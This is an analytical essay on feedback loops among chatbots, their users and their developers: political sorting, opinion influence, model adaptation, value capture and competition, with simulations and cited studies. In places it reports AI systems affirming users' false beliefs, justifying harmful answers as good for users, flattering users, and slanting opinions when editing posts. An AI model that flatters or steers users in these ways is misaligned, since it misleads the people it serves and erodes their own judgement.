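One possible test of whether influence is good is whether people endorse the change on reflection, but successful influence can also produce the endorsement. Bob approves of his conspiracy theories just as Alice approves of her new diet. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 real cases in which users had adopted elaborate false beliefs that Claude had supported, and most of these users expressed continued belief, not regret. People who had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them, however, often regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". Regret can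 therefore reveal some bad influence, but its absence is weak evidence that the influence was good. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but their method could only detect one if the user recognized the harm within the same conversation.

Asking the earlier self instead has the opposite problem, because if Ana's original opinion of rent caps decided the matter, no argument could legitimately change it. A better question might be whether she approves of how her opinion changed. Her earlier and later selves may disagree about rent caps but agree that hearing the best arguments on both sides was a good way to decide. People also differ on what persuasion is acceptable. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, mostly because they wanted to make their own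 decisions or wanted impartial AI. A persuasive model could presumably change these views too.

Another test is whether an influence would still work once the user understood it. If it wouldn't, it probably depended on deception. The false booking confirmations fail this test, while a sound argument passes. But some bad influence would still work after disclosure, since people can enjoy flattery even when they recognize it. In the example of capture without intent, B also has no hidden aim to disclose. Its developer could at most tell users that people who use B tend to move toward its views. Users also can't rely on the model's own account. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

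*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which tries to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry. It considers such inquiry the only general method so far that changes people's views while preserving their autonomy. A chatbot that used this method would ask Ana questions and help her examine her reasons. This seems better than a sales pitch, but whoever chooses the questions can still steer her answer, perhaps without either side noticing.

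We could also ask whether the person can return to their earlier view. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in people's moral judgements after short conversations were still present 14 days later. But durability alone doesn't make influence illegitimate, because a person who has understood a good argument can't easily forget it. A false story whose effect wears off in a week could also still do harm if people vote before then.

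*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. In the example above, B moves the user by 0.04 in the first period and by less in each later one. A limit of 0.05 per period would never stop B, while a total limit of 0.1 would stop it in the third period. It is easier to check whether a system stays within such limits than to check a person's reasons for changing, but the limits would block a sudden change of mind in response to excellent evidence.

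The baseline can include other influences on people. For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an AI system with a human tutor. A similar comparison might work for political opinions. Suppose researchers randomly assigned similar people to A or B, and the two groups came to opposite conclusions about rent caps. At most one group could have followed the better arguments, and which group did so would have depended on the random assignment. Newspapers and schools also leave similar people with different views, so some gap would be normal. A much larger gap than these sources produce would be a reason for concern, even if every user endorsed their new opinion.

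## The view that competition and users' independence keep the loop weak

Sceptics of the loop point out that chatbots are only one influence on people's views, and that people also choose chatbots for reasons other than politics. They can accept that sorting, influence and adaptation all happen and still doubt that these effects are strong enough to reinforce one another.

### People choose for capability, price and convenience

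Most people presumably open a chatbot to fix some code, draft an email or look something up. If so, they will pick one that does this best, is free or is already on their phone, and many will use different chatbots for different jobs. Törnberg and colleagues themselves list quality, price and convenience among the reasons the spiral might never start.

How much this weakens the loop depends on whether people agree about which model is better. Suppose that in the earlier example, with models at −0.05 and 0.05 and α = 4, the model on the right, B, is so good that it attracts 90 percent of users. B's audience is then nearly the whole population, and its feedback pulls B back toward the centre. But about two thirds of the few people who still choose A lean left, so A drifts left. By the simulation's equations, the distance between the models still grows by about 2 percent per round, as it would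 with equal shares. The drift matters less, though, because 90 percent of users choose the same fairly central model.

Quality can stop the spiral if people need different things. Someone who picks model A for its coding and someone who picks model B for its voice mode are both ignoring politics. The parameter α measures the weight of political fit relative to all such personal reasons. If these reasons varied twice as much between people, α would fall from 4 to 2, and small differences between models would shrink. However, if competing models became nearly interchangeable for ordinary tasks, α would rise even if nobody cared more about politics. So even if the argument holds in today's market, it could fail in a later one.

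Using several models doesn't necessarily mix their audiences either. A person who asks B 60 percent of their questions and A the rest gives the models the same feedback as a group of like-minded people, 60 percent of whom use only B and 40 percent only A. In the companion experiment, people still sorted by politics even when accuracy was rewarded.

### Developers decide which feedback counts

A developer can give users' reactions a small weight in training, as Meta's team did with heart reactions. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that developers could also balance the feedback they sample and test how a new version would have turned out with a different audience.

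Such damping can work even when it is incomplete. In the pooling experiment, drawing just a quarter of the feedback from the whole population cut the share of questions that the copies answered differently from 31.9 to 21.3 percent, and drawing half of it cut the share to 16.9 percent. In the simulation, replacing a share p of each model's feedback with the population's average changes the condition for growth to

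(1 − p)·α·E|x| > 1 + λ/η.

With the main settings, the spiral stops once p is a little over a quarter. A developer might reach that level without rivals' data by paying a representative sample of people to rate answers.

But a developer who can resist its audience can also choose a partisan position. Suppose that two developers set their baselines at a small distance b to the left and right of zero. Below the threshold, their models settle at a distance of about

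b / [1 + (η/λ)(1 − α·E|x|)]

from zero. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, feedback roughly halves the difference between the baselines if α is 2, but doubles it if α is 2.7, which is still below the threshold of 2.9. So a loop too weak to create differences can still enlarge the ones that developers put there.

### Earlier fears about echo chambers

Similar warnings about the internet went further than the evidence. Writers predicted "echo chambers", in which people hear mostly opinions like their own, and "filter bubbles", in which algorithms hide other opinions. According to a literature review for the Royal Society, public debate often uses these terms in ways that don't match the scientific work.

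Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, examined the web browsing of 50,000 regular news readers in the United States over three months in 2013. They scored each outlet by the share of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. The outlets of two randomly chosen readers typically differed by 0.11, about the difference between ABC News and Fox News. This difference depended on how people reached an article.

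| Route to the article | Distance between readers, news reports | Distance between readers, opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| News aggregator | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Outlet's own site | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Social media and search separated readers politically somewhat more than going directly to an outlet did, mainly for opinion pieces. But opinion pieces were only 6 percent of what people read, and most reading began on a mainstream outlet's site. Social media and search also showed people more from the other political side than direct visits did.

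But the same study found that about 78 percent of readers got most of their news from a single outlet, and that readers away from the political centre saw very little from the opposing side. Flaxman and colleagues conclude that nearly all users live in echo chambers in this sense, mostly because they go straight to their favourite sites. Choosing a chatbot seems closer to choosing a favourite news site than to scrolling through links posted by friends. The study therefore gives sceptics better evidence against the power of algorithms than against sorting. It measured what people read but not what they came to believe, and it covered only desktop users of Internet Explorer, who were probably older than average.

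Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, later tested the effect on beliefs in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from politically opposed sources. Only about a fifth of users got more than 75 percent from like-minded sources, and political content made up 6.9 percent of what the median user saw.

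The team then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers during the 2020 election. For three months, Facebook showed the treatment group less content from like-minded sources. Such content averaged 36.2 percent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the control group. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

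According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess of Princeton University, three companion papers in *Science* found that neither removing reshared posts nor showing posts in chronological order changed political attitudes, though some conservative users were in a bubble. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) found that chronological order did, however, reduce the time users spent on Facebook and Instagram and increase the amount of political and untrustworthy content in their feeds.

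These large, careful experiments are the best evidence that people's political views can stay the same when the media they see changes. They are weaker evidence that the media they saw before had no effect, because the treatment removed only about a third of the like-minded content. If effects are proportional to exposure, the results still allow all the like-minded content together to have an effect of up to about 0.37 standard deviations. Three months may also be too short to undo years of exposure. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, interprets the four papers as showing that changing feeds is a limited way to reduce polarization, which leaves open what caused it.

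The kind of content may matter more than whether its source agrees with the reader. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a later experiment on X in the summer of 2024. Researchers reranked the feeds of 1,256 American users, filtered out posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility, and found that ranking directly affects political hostility.

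Chatbots could be more persuasive than Facebook feeds because they answer the question a person has just asked and can respond to objections, whereas most of a feed isn't about politics. They could also be less persuasive, because a chatbot isn't a friend and people may care less about agreeing with it. None of the Facebook experiments tested adaptation, since the friends and pages in a feed weren't retrained on the participants' reactions.

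### How rival models can protect a user

Competition may weaken the loop and also help users get good advice from biased models. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that several biased AI models can sometimes serve a person almost as well as one that fully shares the person's goals. In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. Since a prescription for one company's drug is a lost sale for the others, these biases cancel out on average.

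In their general model, a user must choose an action a without knowing the true state of the world y. Let u(a, y) be the value of the result to the user and U_i(a, y) its value to provider i, both between 0 and 1. The condition is that there are weights w_i, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ w_i·U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Some weighted average of the providers' interests then matches the user's interests to within ε, even if no single provider comes close.

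Collina and colleagues use the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer to illustrate why competition matters. Both lawyers know whether the defendant is guilty, but the judge knows only that the probability of guilt is 2/3. The payoffs below aren't scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't affect the argument.

| Decision | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
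| Convict a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is always the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so the condition holds exactly, apart from the scale. Suppose first that each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict on the initial odds. The defence calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge is undecided about the defendants called innocent and acquits them. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, no better than with no advice, while always reaching the correct verdict would give 2.

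Now suppose the prosecutor can respond to the defence. At present only half of the guilty defendants go to prison, which gives the prosecutor an average payoff of 2/3. If the prosecutor told the truth, the judge would convict all of the guilty defendants, and the prosecutor's average would rise to 4/3. The prosecutor therefore tells the truth, and the judge gets 2.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose that the user ends up more than 2ε below what a fully aligned model would have achieved. If any provider switched to offering what that model would have offered, the weighted average of the providers' payoffs would rise. At least one provider would then gain by switching, so this can't be a *Nash equilibrium*, where no provider can gain by changing its model alone. In any Nash equilibrium, the user therefore loses at most 2ε. This holds for a user who consults every model, if a fully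 aligned one could have shown them the best action. It also holds, without that condition, for a user who tests all the models and then uses only the best.

The condition fails if the providers share a bias, and adding more providers with the same bias doesn't help. For example, if every company gains when people spend longer chatting, every weighted average of the companies' interests includes that gain, so none matches the interests of a user who would be better off logging out.

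Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all aim at the user's interests but make random errors. With enough providers, the errors cancel out. But with ten possible actions and ten possible states, the paper's formula requires about 415 independent models to be 95 percent sure that ε is at most 0.1. The formula is cautious, so fewer might be enough in practice. Real markets have far fewer leading developers, though, and these train on overlapping text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

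The team tested the idea of a range on OpinionQA. A weighted mixture of nine language models' answers came closer to individual Americans' survey answers than the best single model did. This is encouraging, but the test measured average error, whereas the theorem requires a close fit for every action and state. The test also used the opinions models expressed, which may differ from what their developers want users to do.

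The argument makes other demanding assumptions. It assumes that the user knows how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it says, that all users have the same interests, and that providers care only about what the user finally does, whether or not the user picks their model. Real companies also want customers, and El and Zou's experiment suggests that writing to win an audience can make messages less truthful.

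The most important assumption in the dispute with the capture view is that the user's preferences stay fixed. Suppose that after many conversations, the judge comes to share the prosecutor's values and convicts everyone. This gives 5/3 by the judge's new values, which is the maximum. The condition now holds with ε = 0, because the judge's interests are identical to one provider's. Convicting everyone also gives 5/3 by the judge's old values, but the maximum under those was 2. Capture can therefore satisfy the theorem's condition perfectly, and moving users toward a provider makes the condition easier to meet.

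Competition might still protect preferences if people hear from rival persuaders. Suppose two models, at −0.4 and 0.4, each move their user 10 percent of the way toward their own position in every period. If a person at 0 always divides their time equally between them, the two pulls cancel out on average. But if the person divides it by political fit, with a weight of α = 4 on fit, any lean to the right sends more of their questions to the model on the right, and they end up at about 0.36. With α = 2, they drift back to 0. Access to several models therefore protects people only if they don't care too much about agreement, or if they deliberately consult models they disagree with.

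### The claim that sceptics must defend

The sceptics' view can hold even if every link exists, as long as the links' combined strength stays below the level at which differences grow. A few modest weaknesses combined can be enough. In the main simulation, neither lowering α from 4 to 3.2 nor drawing 15 percent of each model's feedback from the whole population would stop the spiral on its own. Making both changes would stop it, because (1 − p)·α·E|x| would fall to about 1.1, below the 1.2 needed for the spiral.

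Influence could raise or lower this number. At α = 4 without pooling, the spiral would also stop if moderate chatbots drew users inward until their average distance from the centre fell from 0.41 to below 0.30. If chatbots made people more extreme, more pooling or stronger regularization would be needed to keep the models from moving apart. Even a combined strength below the threshold wouldn't rule out capture, since models that never move can still draw users toward them. To rule it out, sceptics also need evidence that people's own experiences and other sources of information pull them back faster than chatbots pull them away.

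## One model that can produce each outcome

A small model can let sorting, influence and adaptation all operate over many rounds, which none of the calculations so far has done. The model is an illustration that combines published equations, but it does not appear in any of the papers they come from. Its values for influence are assumptions, so it can show how the links interact but not how strong they are.

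### The two equations

Suppose that half of the population starts at −0.4 on the political scale and half at 0.4, like the centres of the two groups in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues. Some rounds later, the groups stand at −x and x, and two models stand at −z and z. The two sides mirror each other, so it is enough to follow the right-leaning group and the model on the right:

new z = z + η[x·tanh(αz) − z] − λz

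new x = x + κ[z·tanh(αz) − x] + ω(0.4 − x)

As before, tanh(αz) is the choice gap between the groups, which rises from 0 toward 1 as the models move apart.

The first equation is the simulation's learning rule, in which η is the model's responsiveness to feedback and λ is the pull back to a baseline at zero. The average view in the right-hand model's audience is now x·tanh(αz).

In the second equation, some of the right-leaning group hear z and the rest hear −z, so on average they hear z·tanh(αz). Using the models moves them a share κ of the way toward that average. Their own experience, friends and other sources pull them a share ω of the way back to 0.4, where they would stand without AI. Both equations assume the models are no further from the centre than the users. If the models are further out, the choice gap is tanh(αx).

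The user rule follows Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 opinion model, in which people repeatedly average what they hear with their starting view. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) applies the same rule to a user and a recommender system. In an older model by DeGroot, nothing pulls people back to their starting view, and everyone in a connected network ends up agreeing, as *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) notes. In the equations above, ω therefore determines whether disagreement survives.

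### Fragmentation and convergence

If users never change (κ = 0), the earlier threshold for growth applies. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, that threshold is α = 3, because everyone is exactly 0.4 from the centre.

Influence raises this threshold. While the models are near the centre, they draw the right-leaning group in from 0.4 to 0.4ω/(κ + ω), and small differences between the models last only if

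α > (1 + λ/η)(1 + κ/ω)/0.4.

With κ = 0.01 and ω = 0.02, the group moves in to about 0.27 and the threshold rises to 4.5, so at α = 4 the models now return to the centre. A given difference between the models still divides users as sharply as before, but the users' feedback is more moderate and no longer pushes the models outward hard enough to keep them apart.

This takes a long time. Users start at 0.4 and moderate slowly, so a small gap between the models widens by roughly 40 percent over about 45 rounds. It takes about 130 rounds to shrink back to its original size. Someone who watched only the first few dozen rounds would reasonably conclude that a spiral had begun. Growing differences between real models over several releases would therefore be weak evidence about where the models will end up.

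Other values give other outcomes. All rows use η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01.

| α | κ | ω | Models settle at | Users settle at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | ±0.26 | ±0.40 | Fragmentation |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | ±0.21 | ±0.32 | Fragmentation, with more moderate users |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | ±0.27 | Models converge, users partly |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Everyone converges |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0 | ±0.38 | Weak loop |

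In the second row, the models move apart while the people using them move closer together, so a study couldn't use one trend as a proxy for the other. The third and fourth rows differ only in ω. The equations track positions but not confidence, so they can't produce lock-in directly. But if people who feel sure of a belief pay less attention to other evidence, ω would fall as they grew more confident, and a population could move from the third row's outcome to the fourth's.

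### What polarization would require

In every row, users end up no further from the centre than they began, because in the equation a group's new view is an average of its present view, the view it gets from the models and its starting view. If the models start closer to the centre than the users, nothing in that average lies beyond 0.4.

In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) prove more generally that when people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, total disagreement between contacts can't grow, however strongly people prefer like-minded company. This holds even if some people never change their minds.

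Dandekar and colleagues show that the result can reverse if people interpret evidence in a biased way. In their model, opinions run from 0 to 1. A person at x multiplies the support they hear for 1 by x^b and the support they hear for 0 by (1 − x)^b, so b = 0 is plain averaging and a higher b means more bias. Suppose a chatbot gives a balanced answer of 0.5, and two users with b = 2 give it as much weight as their own view. The user at 0.6 moves to 0.62 and the user at 0.4 moves to 0.38. If they keep reading balanced answers, they end up at 1 and 0. With b below 1, both would drift to 0.5.

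Polarization could also come from who gives feedback. The few people who rate answers may care more about politics than other users do. Suppose that the only raters are partisans at −0.8 and 0.8 whose views never change. With α = 4, κ = 0.01 and ω = 0.02, the models settle near ±0.66 and move ordinary users from ±0.40 to about ±0.48. Developers could have the same effect by choosing baselines more extreme than their users' views.

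A system that adapts to each person might also make their opinions more extreme. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) simulates one user and a recommender system, and the recommendations had this effect for most choices of the parameters.

It is unclear whether chatbots do this to real people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a sycophantic chatbot made decisions less polarized. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't reverse it, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports the effect in its title, based on three experiments with 3,285 people. Those experiments were about political topics, while most of the decisions in the other study were not, which may explain part of the disagreement.

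### The trade-off between fragmentation and capture

The equations so far can't show capture, because the baseline and the average user are both at zero. Suppose instead that the developers share a baseline B, that users would average V without AI, and that the models stay close enough together for everyone to hear much the same thing. The average user then ends up at wB + (1 − w)V, where

w = κλ/(κλ + ω(η + λ)).

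With κ = 0.01, ω = 0.02, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the weight w on the developers' baseline is about 8 percent. If B is 0.5 and V is 0, the average user ends up at about 0.04. The next table shows how w changes with λ and ω, and gives the value of α at which small differences between models would last.

| ω | λ | α needed for fragmentation | Weight on the developers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 8% |
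| 0.02 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 18 | 45% |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 30 | 71% |

Stronger regularization makes fragmentation less likely, but it also increases capture, since the models move less toward their users. How much this matters depends on how quickly people's other sources of information pull them back (ω). A completely fixed model gets the maximum weight, κ/(κ + ω), which is one third when ω = 0.02 and 83 percent when ω = 0.002. Capture on this scale would be slow, though. In the last row, users take about 90 rounds to get halfway to their final position if the models start at their baseline.

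Pooling avoids this trade-off. It raises the threshold for fragmentation but leaves w the same, because it doesn't change the average feedback across models. A developer worried about both outcomes therefore has a reason to prefer pooling to stronger regularization, if it can get the data.

The extreme cases of the formula help separate the four views. If λ is zero and ω is not, users and models both end up at the users' independent view. If ω is zero and λ is not, both end up at the developers' baseline, which is both convergence and capture. If both λ and ω are zero, users and models meet at a compromise between their starting positions, with weight κ on the models' and η on the users'. For example, with κ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, a model that starts at 0.6 and users who start at 0 meet at 0.1. Whichever side changes more slowly influences the result more, so a developer that rarely learns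 from feedback could gain influence without choosing any baseline.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula for AI systems that edit people's posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, they asked nine language models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models shifted the opinions in the posts in consistent directions, such as in favour of gun control and against atheism. The team then extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model to a network in which an AI system moves every post part of the way toward a position it treats as neutral, so that this position acts like an "invisible neighbor" of every user.

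By their formula, if the AI moves each post 10 percent of the way to its neutral point, and people give their own initial view a weight of 0.3, the average opinion ends up 19 percent of the way there. With a weight of 0.1, it ends up 47 percent of the way. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is evenly balanced across the network. It also assumes that the AI never learns from users, which corresponds to a very large λ.

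A developer's baseline can depend on a single guideline. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested how Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, explained 78 posts about abortion. Its explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The team traced this slant to one of four guidelines in X's instructions, a request for insights that challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the slant was no longer statistically significant.

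### A loop estimated from cable news

Nobody has estimated all these parameters for chatbots, but economists have measured sorting and influence together for American television. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) studied how people chose among CNN, Fox News and MSNBC between 1998 and 2008, and how watching these channels changed their votes.

Conservatives are more likely to watch Fox, so comparing its viewers with everyone else would confuse Fox's influence with this sorting. Martin and Yurukoglu therefore used Fox's channel number on each local cable system to estimate its influence. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and cable companies often numbered new channels in the order they arrived. Fox could therefore be at 25 in one town and 65 in another for reasons unrelated to politics. The team checked that Fox's number didn't predict how an area had voted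 in 1996, before Fox could have had much effect. Satellite customers all had the same national line-up, and Fox's local cable number didn't predict how much they watched it either.

Lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox per week. Among those who watched more for this reason, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points. The estimated effect of MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise.

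Martin and Yurukoglu then fitted a model in which viewers prefer channels close to their own views and move toward the channels they watch. They estimated that watching a channel for an hour a week over a year moves a viewer about 5 percent of the way to the channel's position. They also estimated that someone who shared Fox's position in 2008 was about 45 percent more likely to watch Fox than MSNBC. Together, these estimates imply a loop in which watching a channel makes it more appealing, which leads to more watching.

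| Estimate | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox viewers who began as Democrats and switched | 58% | 27% | 28% |
| MSNBC viewers who began as Republicans and switched | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Fall in the Republican vote share without Fox on cable | 0.46 points | 3.59 points | 6.34 points |

The effect of removing Fox grows mainly because its audience roughly doubled, and partly because the channel moved to the right. The effects on elections are large, but the effect on polarization was small. When Martin and Yurukoglu simulated 10,000 viewers for ten years with the channels' 2008 positions, their index of polarization rose by about 2.5 percent. It rose a little over a third as much when viewers had no preference for like-minded news. Fewer viewers ended up at the extremes, and the whole population shifted to the right.

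They compare this with surveys of Americans' policy views. In one passage they say cable news explains all of the rise in polarization, and in another about two thirds of it. Neither figure means much, because the surveys are also consistent with no rise.

Viewers in this model only average their views with those of the channels they watch, but they still become more polarized because the channels were more extreme than many of their viewers. By 2008, Martin and Yurukoglu place Fox to the right of the median Republican voter and MSNBC slightly to the left of the median Democrat. Viewers also have no independent view to return to (ω = 0), so watching a channel for an hour a week moves them about 40 percent of the way to its position over ten years. If other influences pulled them 20 percent of the way back each year, they would move only about 19 percent of the way. The long-run results depend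 heavily on the assumption that viewers have no independent view, which the study doesn't test.

The channels in the model don't learn from their audiences either, so it covers sorting and influence but not adaptation. But a separate calculation suggests that each channel would have attracted the most viewing with a fairly centrist slant. Fox could have added about 35 minutes to its roughly one hour of weekly viewing per viewer by moving to that position in 2008. A company that adapts to attract everyone may therefore move toward the centre, while a model trained on ratings from its current users moves toward the people it already has. These two kinds of adaptation could pull a chatbot in opposite directions. However, the calculation holds the other channels fixed, and the largest audience isn't always the most profitable.

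The study also gives some idea of how competition limits capture. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated how far the 2008 vote could have swung if an owner had chosen its channels' slant only to help one party or the other. An owner of CNN alone could have moved the vote by about 19 percentage points, and an owner of all three channels by about 29.

### The quantities that divide the four views

The threshold for fragmentation and the weight on the developers' baseline both depend on ratios, so we don't need to know how long a round lasts. The first ratio, η/λ, is a model's responsiveness to feedback divided by the strength of its pull back to the baseline. The second, κ/ω, is a model's influence on users divided by the strength of the users' pull back to their independent views. Which view is right depends largely on these ratios and α.

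| View | α | η/λ | κ/ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models drift apart with their audiences | Above the threshold | High | Low |
| Users and models converge | Below the threshold | High | High |
| Models capture users' values | Any | Low | High |
| The loop is weak | Below the threshold | Any | Low |

Researchers could estimate α with the experiment described earlier on choices and perceived differences. A model trained on feedback from a stable audience should settle η/(η + λ) of the way from its baseline to that audience's average view, so developers could calculate η/λ from their training records.

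The ratio κ/ω is harder to measure, because surveying people right after a conversation measures only κ. Estimating ω requires following the same people after they stop using the model, to see how quickly their views return to those of a comparison group. Suppose a month of use moves people 2 percent of the way toward a model. If half of that shift disappears within a month of stopping, ω is about 0.5 per month, and even years of use would move them only about 4 percent of the way. If half of the shift takes three years to disappear, ω is about 0.02 per month, and steady use would eventually move them about half of the way.

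## Whether people choose models by political and moral fit

The estimates of α come from a single study, the companion experiment mentioned earlier, which Heseltine, Bail and colleagues describe in the 2026 working paper *Political identity drives choice of large language models—even when accuracy is incentivized*. Törnberg and colleagues, who include all of that paper's authors, summarize the experiment's design and main results. The 1,884 American participants first evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. The experiment randomly showed participants either brand names or neutral labels. Some participants began with political questions and others with general knowledge.

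Democrats chose Claude more often than Republicans did, and Republicans chose Grok more often than Democrats did. The gap between the parties rose from 10.3 percentage points to 19.9 in the paid task. This doesn't show that payment increased sorting, because the paid task also came later, when people had already formed impressions of the systems. But if people were picking a model just to show loyalty to their side, payment should have reduced the gap. Perhaps each side expects a model closer to its own politics to be more accurate. People would then sort by politics even if they only wanted the truth, which would support the view that models diverge.

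Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred 71 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had picked among the four at random. The rate was about 77 percent with brand names and 65 percent without, based on the loyalty values Törnberg and colleagues give for the two conditions. Most of the repetition therefore didn't depend on knowing the brand. Törnberg and colleagues don't report the partisan gap among people who saw no brand names, which would help show whether politics explains the repetition.

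### Choosing a fact-checker

People split more sharply along political lines when they chose between two chatbots that differed mainly in their politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built both chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was told to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was the right-leaning equivalent. In one experiment, 293 Americans chose which chatbot would help them check eight political headlines. The left-leaning one attracted 88.8 percent of liberals and 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Liberals were 53 percentage points more likely than conservatives to choose the left-leaning chatbot.

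However, participants chose a bot before reading any answers. They had seen only a short description of each bot with examples of its sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. The result therefore reflects their views of those outlets more than their reactions to a chatbot's slant. The moderates' strong preference suggests that something besides political closeness also mattered, perhaps the outlets' reputation for accuracy. The sample included only about a hundred conservatives, so their 64.2 percent could easily be off by nine points.

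In the other experiment, 412 people used both bots in random order. Trust in a headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a bot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.78 when a bot correctly called it false. The bot's politics made little difference to either effect. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the other side, where trust rose less if the bot also seemed politically distant from the participant. Participants followed wrong verdicts too, and their trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 when a bot called it false.

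So people preferred a bot that shared their politics, but they believed one that didn't almost as much. This suggests that users may not discount what a slanted model tells them. It also means that choosing models by political fit can affect people's beliefs whenever the models differ in accuracy. The right-leaning bot labelled 80 to 86 percent of true headlines correctly, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the left-leaning bot, so conservatives who chose the bot that shared their politics tended to get slightly worse help.

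The best evidence of sorting outside experiments comes from X, where users can call on either Grok or Perplexity by mentioning its account in a post. Price and convenience therefore probably explain little of the choice. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users made to the two bots between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

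Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than other posts, so Grok wasn't simply more lenient toward Republicans. But the choice of bot mattered, because the two agreed on only 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6 percent one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Because these requests are public, some users may pick the bot that their followers will believe, and they might choose differently in private.

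### Reactions to answers and to brands

To find out whether people notice a slant in the answers themselves, researchers have to hide which model wrote them. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in the study of perceived slant mentioned earlier, which covered 24 models and 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymous answers, and that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were slanted.

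The slant was to the left, but its size varied. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, and people saw a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and people saw no slant on 21 topics. The two models were 0.15 apart. If this scale matched the one in the political simulation, each model would be 0.075 from the midpoint between them. That distance is between the two that Törnberg and colleagues assumed when they estimated α. But nobody has shown that the scales match, and slant is easier to notice in a direct comparison than in separate conversations.

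Grok's place in the ranking is surprising, given who uses it. Its developer, xAI, had the second most left-slanted models in the spring of 2025. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer. In roughly the same months, Republicans on X were turning to Grok for fact-checks. They were presumably responding to its brand, including its owner, Elon Musk, rather than to a conservative slant in its answers. The comparison is imperfect because Grok's bot on X can answer differently from the versions developers access directly. Renault and colleagues found that the developer versions agreed with human fact-checkers more often.

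A survey experiment by Renault and colleagues tested the effect of the bot's name more directly. Its 1,592 participants read fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Grok's answers may since have moved closer to its reputation, although recent tests have had conflicting results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a *Washington Post* test in which Grok still leaned left more often than right. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which Grok and an OpenAI model backed opposite parties. That second test used a developer interface and forced the models to name a candidate. The ordinary apps declined to name one when given the same question, so most users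 wouldn't have seen this contrast.

### What sorting by brand would do

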